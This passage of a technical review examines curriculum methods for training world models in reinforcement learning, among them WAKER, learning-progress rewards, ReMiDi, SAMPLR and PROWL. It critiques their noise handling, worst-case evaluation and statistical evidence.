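Learning progress is a more selective remedy, since the error on static never improves. WAKER-R, the version of WAKER that scores environments by how much their disagreement falls, seems to be built for this. It does protect against an error that has stopped falling altogether, but it still favors the noisy environment when disagreement falls as $\sigma^2/n$. When the data in both environments doubles, the disagreement drops from 0.001 to 0.0005 in the quiet environment and from 0.1 to 0.05 in the noisy one. WAKER-R subtracts the new value from the old, so the noisy environment appears to make 100 times as much progress. Comparing the proportional falls would at least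 score the two environments equally, since the disagreement halved in both.

Rigter and colleagues report no test with injected noise, so their preference for WAKER-M over WAKER-R is untested in the setting where choosing environments by progress should help most. Their terrain probably contains some irreducible uncertainty, because the terrain settings don't determine where each hill stands. A model then can't fully predict a hill before it comes into view, and its errors would be larger on steep ground. WAKER-M did well on this terrain anyway, but the noise there is mild compared with a screen of static.

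Hou and colleagues use proportional progress in realised error. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), has two networks. The dynamics model predicts the next observation, and the error model predicts how wrong the dynamics model was before its latest update. The exploration reward is

$$r_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \log \mathrm{MSE}_t ,$$

where $\mathrm{MSE}_t$ is the dynamics model's mean squared error on the new observation and $g$ is the error model's prediction of the earlier log error. If an update cuts the error in some situation from 0.20 to 0.10, the reward there is $\log 2$, or 0.69. On static, the error is about the same before and after, so the reward averages zero.

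One could instead store the previous dynamics model and compare it with the current one on the same observation. Hou and colleagues prove that a comparison with a single earlier model can be negative even when the data were informative, and that averaging over earlier models prevents this. They also prove that, under independent Gaussian noise with constant variance, the averaged reward is at least a constant times the information gain. A small reward therefore implies a small gain, but a large reward can still come with little information.

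In a test with handwritten digits, an image of 0 was always followed by the same image, while an image of 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's reward fell to zero for both after about 150 steps. The reward from AMA, a competing method that subtracts a learned estimate of the noise from the prediction error, took about 400 steps to fall to zero and was higher for the random digits until then.

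Hou and colleagues also tested a car in a valley, measuring how many of 100 combinations of position and speed the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. These are some of the results, with standard deviations over five runs:

| Exploration reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Loss |
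|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% ± 9.1 | 67.0% ± 14.6 | 12% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% ± 2.0 | 61.0% ± 5.0 | 33% |
| Error minus estimated noise (AMA) | 33.0% ± 12.3 | 13.2% ± 4.6 | 60% |
| Error in features tied to the agent's actions | 90.9% ± 5.1 | 12.8% ± 3.2 | 86% |

Disagreement did worse with noise, but still much better than the rewards based on prediction error. LPM's lead over disagreement in the noisy version was smaller than the statistical uncertainty, and without noise disagreement was clearly better. LPM compared more favourably in a 3D maze, where it visited the most states in both noisy versions. Without noise, it visited almost as many as the best other method, about 1,269 against 1,276.

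A reward for progress can't favour an environment until the model starts to improve there. Suppose the model's error on ice stays flat for the first 50 episodes, until the encoder learns to distinguish ice from rock, and then falls quickly. With ten environments, WAKER's random draws give ice 2% of the episodes. If WAKER-R almost never picks ice otherwise, collecting those 50 episodes takes about 2,500 episodes of training, compared with 500 under domain randomisation. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, LPM's reward faded as the agent exhausted the familiar rooms and rose sharply when it reached a new area at around 20 million steps. Progress in that area couldn't have drawn the agent there, because the model can't make progress on an area that the agent hasn't yet seen.

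### Estimating the error floor

Another approach is to estimate the lowest error the model could ever reach and reward only the error above that. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) derives this reward from a broader goal, which is to reward each training step for the total improvement on every transition seen so far. Computing that total directly requires rerunning the model on the whole history at every step.

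Adding up the improvements over a whole run makes the problem much simpler. If a transition's error is 5 when the agent visits it and later updates bring it to 3 and then to 2, where it stays, the improvements are 2 and 1. Their sum is just the first error minus the last. Without discounting, the total over the run is therefore

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big[e_t(\theta_t) - e_t(\theta_{\mathrm{end}})\big],$$

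where $e_t(\theta)$ is the error on the transition visited at step $t$ when the model has weights $\theta$. (In this formula $\theta$ stands for network weights, not environment parameters.) The agent can't know the final error in advance, so a small network, the critic, estimates it. After each update of the world model, the critic trains on the error that remains. The reward is the current error minus the critic's estimate.

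Setting the estimate to zero gives the raw-error reward that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. Using the error after a single update as the estimate gives one-step learning progress, but that error is a poor estimate of the floor because it relies on one noisy outcome and a model that has barely started to learn.

Bhaskara and Wang tested the rewards on a 30 by 30 grid. Each cell in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit, so the best possible prediction is grey everywhere, with an error of $\sqrt{200} \times 0.5 = 7.07$. The agent starts on the noisy side of the border and takes 35,000 steps. The table shows the final error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs.

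| Exploration reward | Final error | Time in the learnable half, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random actions) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Error above a floor stored for each cell | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Error above the critic's floor | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Error above the true floor | 1.74 | 95.3% |

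The agent that followed raw error learned almost nothing, and the agent that followed one-step progress did worse than one that moved randomly. Random movement is a strong baseline here because the grid has no obstacles and the learnable half is next to the start.

Time in the learnable half doesn't fully explain the ranking. The agent that sought out rarely visited cells spent more time there than the random agent but finished with more than twice the error. The order of visits probably matters, because the model trains on each observation once, as it arrives, and can forget earlier cells. WAKER trains on stored data from the whole run, so it should be less sensitive to order, and the gaps in error between the rewards could be quite different.

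The critic came within 5% of the true noise floor by step 400, long before the world model had learned the patterns. How unpredictable a cell is can be easier to learn than what the cell shows. But the critic can count an untrained model's error as noise. For about the first 500 steps, its noise estimate for the learnable cells rose, although their true floor is zero, and this rise lowered the reward for visiting them.

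An estimate that is too high can also last, because it keeps the agent from collecting the data that would correct it, just as an underestimated error would keep WAKER from collecting data in an environment. In this experiment the agent moved at random 30% of the time, which helps reduce this problem.

The estimated floor also includes any error that the network is too small to remove. Bhaskara and Wang see this as an efficient use of limited capacity. For minimax regret it is a weakness, because that error harms a policy trained in the model whatever its cause, and the score would not reflect it. They tested the method only on this grid, with one floor per cell, so it isn't known how well a critic would work on camera images or whole environments.

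A model can also learn features that leave out the noise. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to recognise which states tend to follow a given state and action, and rewards the agent for actions whose consequences are hard for the network to recognise. Static that changes at every step doesn't help with this task, so the features can leave it out, and Mohamed and colleagues report that noise did not affect performance in a noisy-TV test. But the agent would still earn a high reward every time it used a trapdoor that drops it into a random room, because randomness with lasting effects makes the future hard to predict.

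### Regret that cannot be reduced

Curricula for policies have a related problem, even with a perfect measure of regret. Suppose two mazes look identical to the agent, but at a T-junction the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The agent gets 1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. The best it can do is guess, which earns 0 on average, while a specialist for either maze earns 1. The regret is therefore 1 in both mazes, and no training can lower it. If the family also contains ordinary mazes where an agent can earn at most 0.9, their regret is always lower, so a regret-maximising curriculum will never choose them.

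Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) call this regret stagnation in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Unlike the unsolvable levels discussed earlier, these are solvable for anyone who knows where the goal is, so the regret stays high.

Their method, ReMiDi, works through the levels in stages:

1. It trains the agent with an ordinary regret-based curriculum for a fixed number of steps.
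2. It starts a new buffer and rejects any level that the agent can't tell apart from those in earlier buffers.
3. It trains on the new buffer, but updates the policy only in situations that the earlier levels can't produce.
4. It repeats the last two steps a few times.

Beukman and colleagues prove that, if every stage reaches equilibrium, the agent keeps its minimax-regret guarantee and no stage increases the largest regret on the remaining levels.

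In one experiment, an agent had to pull the correct lever out of 64. Some levels showed the agent which lever was correct, while others hid it and had rewards ten times as large. Guessing in a hidden level has a regret of 19.7, while the regret in a visible level can't exceed 2. Robust PLR, given exact regret scores, trained almost entirely on hidden levels and failed the visible ones. ReMiDi solved all the visible levels and did equally well on the hidden ones. In simulated robot tests, adding levels that required an action the agent couldn't guess cut robust PLR's score on a two-legged walker to 126, compared with 344 for ReMiDi.

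Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to cause the problem, and they note that it hasn't been serious in many earlier benchmarks, partly because a single policy can often do well on every level. The usual regret proxies are also too rough to consistently identify levels with irreducible regret, so better estimates could make stagnation more common. ReMiDi requires knowing which observations each level can produce, which is easy in a small maze but hard when the observations are camera images.

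A curriculum based on ideal model error would avoid this problem. A model that puts the goal on each side half the time has a total variation distance of zero, so the curriculum would stop collecting data from the T-junctions. The policy's regret there would still be 1. The reward-free bound doesn't include that regret because it assumes that the history reveals which environment the agent is in.

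### Wrong beliefs from skewed sampling

When the history doesn't reveal the environment, an agent has to rely on how common each possibility is, and a curriculum changes those frequencies. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an agent that passes through up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana, without knowing which is correct. The reward is 3 for a correct apple and 10 for a correct banana. If the apple is correct 70% of the time, always choosing the banana averages 3.0 and always choosing the apple averages 2.1. But if the curriculum makes the apple correct 80% of the time, the banana averages only 2.0 and the apple 2.4, so the agent learns to choose the apple, which is the worse choice at the original 70%.

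In this task, the curriculum can control the rooms and leave the fruit to chance, because the fruit matters only at the end. Black ice on a racetrack is a harder case. The ice is invisible to the car and gives it none of the usual grip, so the car needs practice on icy tracks even though ice is rare. If the curriculum provides that practice, the car may learn to drive as if ice were everywhere and go too slowly in good weather.

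Jiang and colleagues built SAMPLR so that the car can practice on the tracks the curriculum selects without learning a false belief about how often ice occurs. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's exact physical state and redraws the hidden ice according to its true frequency, given everything the car has experienced so far. The car chooses its actions from its actual observations, but learns from the reward and next state in the second simulator. The table shows average returns on copies of Formula One tracks.

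| Ice on the track | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | Robust PLR with ice at its true frequency | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution (about 6% of tiles) | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% of tiles | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

Robust PLR was the worst method in every row because it chose tracks with too little ice, not because it made the car too cautious. It probably chose those tracks because clear tracks have higher returns and its regret estimates grow with the returns. So it's hard to predict which way a curriculum will skew the frequencies. SAMPLR needs the true distribution of ice and a simulator that can return to any state.

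A world model can pick up the same false beliefs. Suppose that one road in ten is icy, that icy and dry roads look alike, and that the curriculum spends 63% of its episodes on ice. Until the car first brakes, the model has only the frequencies in its training data to go on, so it predicts a skid with probability 0.63 instead of 0.1. A policy trained inside it will start every journey too slowly. Once the car has braked, the model can tell from the history which kind of road it is on, and the bias disappears. Jiang and colleagues prove more generally that skewed sampling doesn't change a policy's best decision if the history fully determines the hidden parameters and the curriculum still covers every case.

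If the designer knows the true frequencies, they can reweight the stored data during training. Counting each icy episode 0.16 times and each dry one 2.4 times restores ice to its true 10% share while keeping the variety of the icy recordings. But this also removes much of the extra influence the curriculum gave to ice. If nobody knows how common ice will be, there is no correct frequency to restore. Minimax regret is meant for that situation, but at the start of each journey the model will still predict ice at whatever rate the curriculum happened to produce.

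### Signs that a curriculum is chasing noise

The clearest sign of unlearnable noise is an environment that keeps receiving a large share of the episodes while its realised error stays flat. To detect this, the program has to log the share, the disagreement and the realised error separately for each environment. Disagreement alone can mislead, because it may keep falling slowly as the networks average out the noise.

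A flat error can also mean that progress has paused or that the network is too small. If the simulator can return to an earlier state, the designer can estimate the noise floor directly by repeating one action from that state, say 50 times with different random seeds, and measuring the variance of the outcomes. On the gravel, a realised error of 0.22 would be almost all noise, while an error of 0.40 would leave plenty to learn. The repeats also need to resample anything hidden from the robot, such as ice, in line with what it has observed so far, or the estimated floor will be too low.

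A physical robot can't repeat a moment exactly, but the designer can train a copy of the model on half of the data from the suspect environment. If the copy predicts new episodes from that environment as well as the full model does, doubling the data again is unlikely to help much.

The designer can also test the score with a known source of noise by copying an easy environment, filling a corner of the copy's camera image with static, and adding the copy to the family. If the curriculum samples the copy for many more episodes than the original, the score is responding to noise. Running WAKER-M and WAKER-R on such a family would provide the missing comparison between them.

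None of these checks would detect learnable but unhelpful behaviour, such as the camera-spinning in Minecraft, so someone has to watch the recordings. To detect false beliefs about hidden conditions, the designer has to check the model's predictions at the start of an episode, before the robot has found out where it is. The designer can draw new episodes at their real frequencies and compare how often the model predicts a skid in the first few steps with how often one happens.

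## Testing whether the world model became more robust

A direct test of a minimax-regret curriculum would train policies in the finished world model and measure their largest regret across the test environments. This again requires knowing the best achievable return in every test environment, which is unknown. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) avoids exact regret for the same reason and picks its training levels by learnability.

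Rigter and colleagues instead report conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 0.1, the average result over the worst tenth of test runs. They run each policy in 100 random environments, sort the results from lowest to highest, and average the first ten:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} R_{(i)}.$$

On hilly terrain, $R$ is the return. In Clean Up and Car Clean Up, $R$ is the share of blocks in the right place at the end of the episode. In Car Clean Up, a small car pushes the blocks.

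### What the worst tenth measures

CVaR is a milder form of the worst-return rule and has the same weakness. A low result can mean that the policy is poor or that the terrain is hard for everyone. Suppose that 90 test terrains are gentle and ten are steep:

| | Return on gentle terrain | Return on steep terrain | CVaR at 0.1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 950 | 300 | | |
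| Policy A | 900 | 280 | 280 | 50 |
| Policy B | 500 | 290 | 290 | 450 |

CVaR ranks B first because B earns ten more points on steep ground, even though it loses nearly half of the achievable return everywhere else. That loss is visible in the average return, which is 838 for A and 479 for B, so a CVaR score should always come with the average.

Clean Up comes closer to measuring regret because its score cannot exceed 1, which means every block was placed. The regret is therefore at most 1 minus the score, and exactly that if a perfect robot could always finish in time. A CVaR of 0.711 means that the average regret over the worst ten runs is at most 0.289. But nine runs at 0.79 and one at 0 would also give 0.711, and only the run at 0 would count for minimax regret.

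The best return on each terrain is unknown, but a comparison of two policies is still informative, because in any one environment the best return cancels out:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi_B, \theta) - \mathrm{Regret}(\pi_A, \theta) = V(\pi_A, \theta) - V(\pi_B, \theta).$$

If two policies have the same ten worst terrains and one has a CVaR 69 points higher, its average regret on those ten is 69 points lower. The comparison leaves out the other 90 terrains, and the largest regret may be on one of them.

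Chance also affects which runs count as the worst. If all 100 terrains were equally hard and a policy's returns followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50, the worst ten runs would still average nearly 90 points below the mean. A policy with less variable returns would have a higher worst-ten average even if its expected return were no better on any terrain.

Rutherford and colleagues correct for this by testing twice. They run the agent ten times on each of 10,000 random, solvable levels, then rerun it on the levels with the lowest success rates and report only the new results. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 90% on every level. In the first test, it would succeed only about six times in ten on the worst 1% of levels, purely through bad luck. When rerun on those levels, it would succeed about nine times in ten.

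The larger sample also matters because only one random Walker terrain in 45 comes from the steep, jagged corner of the range. A sample of 100 contains about two such terrains, and roughly one sample of that size in ten contains none. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 220.

### The methods WAKER had to beat

Besides domain randomisation, Rigter and colleagues compared WAKER with three other ways of choosing environments. One of them, gradual expansion, uses domain randomisation to draw a new environment in 20% of episodes and otherwise samples from the environments it has already seen. On terrain this is nearly WAKER without the error scores, so comparing the two shows whether the scores help. Gradual expansion is a weaker control in Clean Up because it keeps the default distribution's many empty arenas, whereas WAKER's error buffer would draw evenly from the 35 settings if all scores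 were equal.

The other two baselines rely on an expert to identify the complex environments. The hardest-environment oracle collects all its data in a single setting, either the highest and most tightly packed hills or the largest arena with two blocks of each colour. The re-weighting oracle uses domain randomisation for 20% of episodes and draws the other 80% from the complex end of the range, either steep, jagged terrain or the largest arena with four blocks of any colour. If WAKER can't beat the re-weighting oracle, a designer who already knows which environments are hard has little use for error estimates.

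Rigter and colleagues did five training runs, or seeds, of each method in each of four domains. Five runs give little evidence about a single task, so they also pooled the tasks. They divided each score by the highest score that any method reached on that task, then estimated the probability that one method scores higher than another, regardless of the margin. They counted a difference as significant if the 95% confidence interval for that probability was entirely above 0.5.

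Each method has 70 results, from 14 tasks and five seeds, but they come from only 20 world models. All five Walker tasks use the same five models, so one model that happens to train well raises five scores. A confidence interval that treats the 70 results as independent will be too narrow.

### Results within the training range

These are some of the CVaR scores with disagreement-seeking exploration (mean ± standard deviation over five seeds):

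| Task | WAKER-M | Domain randomisation | Gradual expansion | Re-weighting oracle | Hardest-environment oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, sorting | 0.711 ± 0.09 | 0.397 ± 0.12 | 0.426 ± 0.09 | 0.482 ± 0.14 | 0.240 ± 0.13 |
| Car Clean Up, sorting | 0.894 ± 0.04 | 0.665 ± 0.14 | 0.641 ± 0.09 | 0.624 ± 0.15 | 0.041 ± 0.07 |
| Walker, walking | 818 ± 15 | 749 ± 40 | 741 ± 44 | 792 ± 32 | 543 ± 85 |
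| Walker, running | 313 ± 20 | 280 ± 18 | 300 ± 17 | 306 ± 15 | 223 ± 19 |
| Hopper, hopping | 342 ± 35 | 279 ± 43 | 268 ± 49 | 346 ± 29 | 223 ± 23 |
| Hopper, standing | 640 ± 68 | 662 ± 52 | 625 ± 81 | 657 ± 82 | 507 ± 90 |

WAKER-M beat domain randomisation on 13 of the 14 tasks, and the pooled difference is significant. The largest gains were on block-pushing tasks. Rigter and colleagues used sorting in Clean Up to choose the temperature, which may inflate that result slightly, but they did no tuning on Car Clean Up, where the gain is still 0.23. The walking gain of 69 points is between three and four times its standard error. Some other tasks left little room for improvement, such as standing with the Walker, where the scores were 941 and 937.

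The exception was the Hopper standing task, where WAKER-M scored 22 points lower. The standard error of that difference is about 38, so the difference could easily be due to chance. WAKER-R, the version that favours environments where the error is falling fastest, scored 699 on the same task.

Gradual expansion did about as well as domain randomisation. It revisits familiar terrain much as WAKER does, so WAKER-M's 77-point lead over it on walking is good evidence that the error scores help.

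The re-weighting oracle is a stronger baseline. On terrain it roughly matched WAKER-M, so knowing that steep, jagged ground is hard helped about as much as ten networks' estimates. It did much worse with blocks, scoring only 0.482 on sorting. Rigter and colleagues suggest that it spent so many episodes on four-block arenas that it saw too little variety. An expert could probably write a better rule for Clean Up, but this one looked sensible in advance.

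WAKER-M did better without giving up performance elsewhere, unlike policy B in the example. It averaged 0.973 over all 100 runs for sorting in Clean Up, compared with 0.929 for domain randomisation. The gap looks small because 46% of random arenas contain no blocks and automatically score 1. On the arenas with blocks, the averages work out at about 0.95 and 0.87.

Rigter and colleagues conclude that the extra robustness did not reduce average performance. In the pooled comparison, WAKER-M is significantly better on average. On terrain alone, however, its average was below that of domain randomisation on five of the eight tasks. Most of these differences were tiny, such as 393 against 398 for running. The largest, 729 against 794 for standing with the Hopper, was less than two standard errors. A slightly lower average on terrain would not be surprising, since domain randomisation trains on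 exactly the distribution that the average covers.

WAKER reduced the image prediction error on the worst tenth of trajectories most clearly in the two block-pushing domains, where its policies also gained the most. The regret bound would lead one to expect this, although the comparison covers only four domains and measures pixel error instead of total variation distance. The test behaviour also differed between domains, since trained policies controlled the Hopper and the car in Car Clean Up, while the Walker and the robot in Clean Up acted at random.

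Among policies trained in earlier snapshots of the world models, WAKER's lead in the worst tenth tended to grow as the robot collected more data. The lead could well have been larger with longer runs, but the experiments stop at six days.

### Unfamiliar environments

Rigter and colleagues also tested the policies outside the training range. One test used terrain with hills 25% closer together than any in training, and another used stairs. The block-pushing robots were tested in an arena with five blocks, after training with at most four. The scores are averages over tasks and test runs, so they measure typical performance in new conditions, not the worst case.

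| Test | WAKER-M | Domain randomisation | Re-weighting oracle | Hardest-environment oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, extra block | 0.530 | 0.329 | 0.515 | 0.475 |
| Car Clean Up, extra block | 0.767 | 0.598 | 0.695 | 0.676 |
| Walker, steep | 660 | 603 | 674 | 665 |
| Walker, stairs | 666 | 623 | 684 | 642 |
| Hopper, steep | 322 | 260 | 300 | 297 |
| Hopper, stairs | 398 | 404 | 396 | 334 |

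The steep and extra-block tests lie just past the end of the range where WAKER collects most of its data, so a method can do well on them simply by training near that end. In Clean Up with the extra block, the hardest-environment oracle, which collected all its data in one arena setting, achieved 73% of WAKER-M's gain over domain randomisation. On steep ground with the Walker, both oracles scored slightly higher than WAKER-M.

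Stairs are a better test of generalisation because they are a different kind of terrain from rolling hills. WAKER-M gained 43 points on stairs with the Walker, mostly in walking forwards and backwards, but with the Hopper it scored about the same as domain randomisation. The hardest-environment oracle did badly on stairs with the Hopper, which suggests that training on one extreme terrain doesn't help much on other kinds.

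### Weaker exploration, a shared model and the cost

WAKER-M still had a significant advantage in the pooled results when the robot explored at random. In Car Clean Up, its worst-tenth sorting score was 0.433, against 0.337 for domain randomisation. With the Walker, it scored 244 for walking, against 224. Every method failed with the Hopper, so the choice of terrain made no difference there. Random exploration also delayed WAKER's benefit in Clean Up. Its average performance was lower than domain randomisation's early in training, probably because the robot spent its early episodes in complicated arenas, but overtook it later.

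The single model trained on both Clean Up and the Walker was much weaker than the separate models. With WAKER-M, the worst-tenth score for walking was 539, compared with 818 for a dedicated Walker model, and the score for sorting was 0.348, compared with 0.711. The shared model split about eight million steps between the two domains, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from sharing a model rather than having less data. WAKER-M still scored higher than domain randomisation for walking on steep ground, 421 to 383, but only four points higher on stairs.

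Each world model took six days on an Nvidia V100 GPU. Rigter and colleagues report a total of 120 models and about 720 GPU-days. That total appears to be too low, because their tables contain nine combinations of sampling method and exploration policy, which would make 180 models and 1,080 GPU-days for four domains and five seeds. WAKER itself should add little computation to a run that explores by disagreement, because such exploration already needs the ensemble.

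### PROWL against extra training alone

PROWL, which fine-tunes a Minecraft world model on failures that an explorer finds, raises a different question. Any model may improve with more training on fresh gameplay, whether or not the gameplay targets its failures. Güzel and colleagues therefore ran the same loop with the explorer frozen as the reference policy. The frozen version gave the world model as many updates as PROWL and used the same half share of human recordings, but it did not search for errors. (The match covers the world model only, since PROWL also spends computing time on training its explorer.)

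The main test used 300 human recordings of three tasks absent from training: making a waterfall, building a village house and making an animal pen. The hardest clips are the ones where the pretrained model had the highest latent error. In this table, the share due to fine-tuning alone is the baseline's improvement over the pretrained model divided by PROWL's improvement.

| | All 300 clips | Hardest 75 | Hardest 30 |
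|---|---|---|---|
| Latent error, pretrained | 0.6514 | 0.8804 | 0.9888 |
| Latent error, baseline | 0.6446 | 0.8182 | 0.9173 |
| Latent error, PROWL | 0.6288 | 0.8102 | 0.9026 |
| Share due to fine-tuning alone | 30% | 89% | 83% |
| PROWL's advantage over the baseline | 2.5% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Flow error, pretrained | 28.16 | 32.39 | 37.14 |
| Flow error, baseline | 25.61 | 27.87 | 31.56 |
| Flow error, PROWL | 24.60 | 26.07 | 29.38 |
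| Share due to fine-tuning alone | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| PROWL's advantage over the baseline | 3.9% | 6.5% | 6.9% |

Most of the improvement in flow error, which measures wrong motion, would have happened without the search for failures. But the search accounts for 70% of the improvement in latent error on all clips.

Güzel and colleagues write that PROWL's gains grow on the harder clips. Compared with the baseline, its gains grow for motion but not for latent error, where the advantage shrinks from 2.5% to 1.0% on the hardest quarter. A curriculum that targets failures ought to help most on hard cases, so only the motion result supports the method. The comparison with the pretrained model also exaggerates the gains on hard clips. Some clips are in the hard group because the pretrained model happened to do unusually badly on them, and almost any retrained model would do better there. The baseline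 comparison mostly avoids this problem.

PROWL had its largest advantages in other tests, for which Güzel and colleagues used the setting with the tighter anchor to human-like play. On failures found by other training runs, its latent error was 5.8% lower than the baseline's and its flow error up to 8.9% lower. This test favours PROWL because those clips resemble its training data more than the baseline's. On 30 longer predictions of 10.8 seconds each, a perceptual measure of image error was 0.743 for the pretrained model, 0.745 for the baseline and 0.695 for PROWL. Extra fine-tuning alone did not improve that measure, although it did improve a second measure of image similarity.

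Each setting had only one training run, and the main advantages are only a few percent. Testing on 300 clips reduces the uncertainty from the choice of clips, but it doesn't measure how much the results would vary between training runs. All of the evidence comes from one game, Minecraft. Güzel and colleagues show that the finished model predicts the game somewhat better, but they trained no task policies inside it, so we don't know whether such a policy would play any better.

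PROWL stays within Minecraft, and ConfAL-WM chooses among existing recordings, so neither chooses environments for a large world model. They also don't show whether the developers of the largest commercial world models choose training environments by model error.

### The curriculum in MIST-WM

The evidence for the curriculum in MIST-WM is that performance dropped when Feng and colleagues replaced it with a random order. They ran five seeds but show the results only in a bar chart, without stating the size of the drop.

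The test suits their purpose better than it suits a reward-free curriculum. The score in their main text includes the error in predicting rewards, and in Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, the agent gets 230,000 more steps to adapt to each new task. The results are average success rates, not worst cases.

Feng and colleagues divide each result by that of an agent that receives the true state of the environment directly, which WAKER's scoring does not do. This ratio is much closer to regret than a raw score is, because a hard task also lowers the reference agent's score. The complete system often reaches about 0.9 in the generalisation tests, or about 10% below this strong reference. It takes 0.75 GPU-days per Meta-World run, compared with 0.50 for the DreamerV3 model it builds on, but the system includes much more than the curriculum.

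### What a convincing test would include

A better test of minimax regret would put a reference return next to every result. The designer could pick a few dozen test terrains and train a specialist on each of them in the conventional simulator. If $\Pi$ is the set of all policies that anyone has trained, including the specialists, then

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Regret}}(\pi, \theta) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} V(\pi', \theta) - V(\pi, \theta)$$

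can't exceed the true regret. A large value would prove that a policy falls short, while a small one could also mean that the specialists are poor. A rougher version needs no new training at all. With nine methods and five seeds, Rigter and colleagues already had 45 policies for each task, and the best of them on each terrain could serve as the reference.

The test terrains should include many from the rare corners of the range, with several runs on each and a second round on the worst. The block-pushing experiments also need a control that samples the 35 settings uniformly, and WAKER still needs a test with added noise.

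The number of seeds should depend on the size of the effect. Five are enough to see the improvement in sorting. An 80% chance of detecting a 22-point difference in standing with the Hopper would require nearly 120 runs per method, or about 1,400 GPU-days for two methods, so it makes more sense to leave a difference that small undecided.

The tasks are a harder problem. The regret bound covers every possible reward function, and 14 tasks are a tiny sample of those. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, propose testing models with questions about how an environment works as a whole, such as whether one state is reachable from another. No single set of recorded episodes need contain the answer. In their protocol, WorldTest, an agent first explores an environment without rewards and may reset it at will. The protocol then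 turns a question into a task:

$$\tau: (\mathcal{M}, \xi) \mapsto (\mathcal{M}', R, H).$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the original environment and $\xi$ is a randomly drawn question. $\mathcal{M}'$ is an altered environment in which the agent acts for $H$ steps, and $R$ scores its behaviour. The score depends only on what the agent does, so the protocol can compare learners with completely different internal models.

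Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds with three kinds of task in each:

- In masked-frame prediction, the agent sees a partly hidden episode and picks the correct final picture from six options.
- In change detection, one rule of the environment changes partway through, and the agent has to report when. A late answer earns partial credit and an early one earns nothing.
- In planning, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a target arrangement.

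All three tests would work for the Walker. The tester could hide the ground under the robot's feet and have the model predict the missing part of the image, make the surface slippery mid-episode and check whether the model detects the change, or ask for a sequence of actions that ends in a particular posture. Change detection seems especially useful, because a model has to predict normal footing on each kind of terrain before it can detect a change. The tester would report scores for the worst terrains as well as the average. AutumnBench includes 17 environments with random outcomes, and including a similar share of noisy terrains would show whether a curriculum wastes data on them.

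Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five AI models from 2025, and the people did better on all three kinds of task. Much stronger models have since replaced those five, so that gap is out of date. The comparison also favored the people, because their score on each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt.

The protocol would need two changes. The agent is told before exploration which kind of task will follow, but a reward-free curriculum shouldn't have that information. A low score can also come from poor exploration, a poor model or poor planning, so the methods would have to share an exploration policy and planner and differ only in their choice of environments.

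The amount of practice inside the model also needs to be equal across curricula. Keller and colleagues found that, in the survival game Craftax, training a policy for longer in a finished world model can improve its first attempts at a task but impair learning once the agent returns to the real game. The ranking of two curricula could therefore depend on whether the tester measures performance immediately or after further experience. For a robot that will keep learning after deployment, the tester should measure both.
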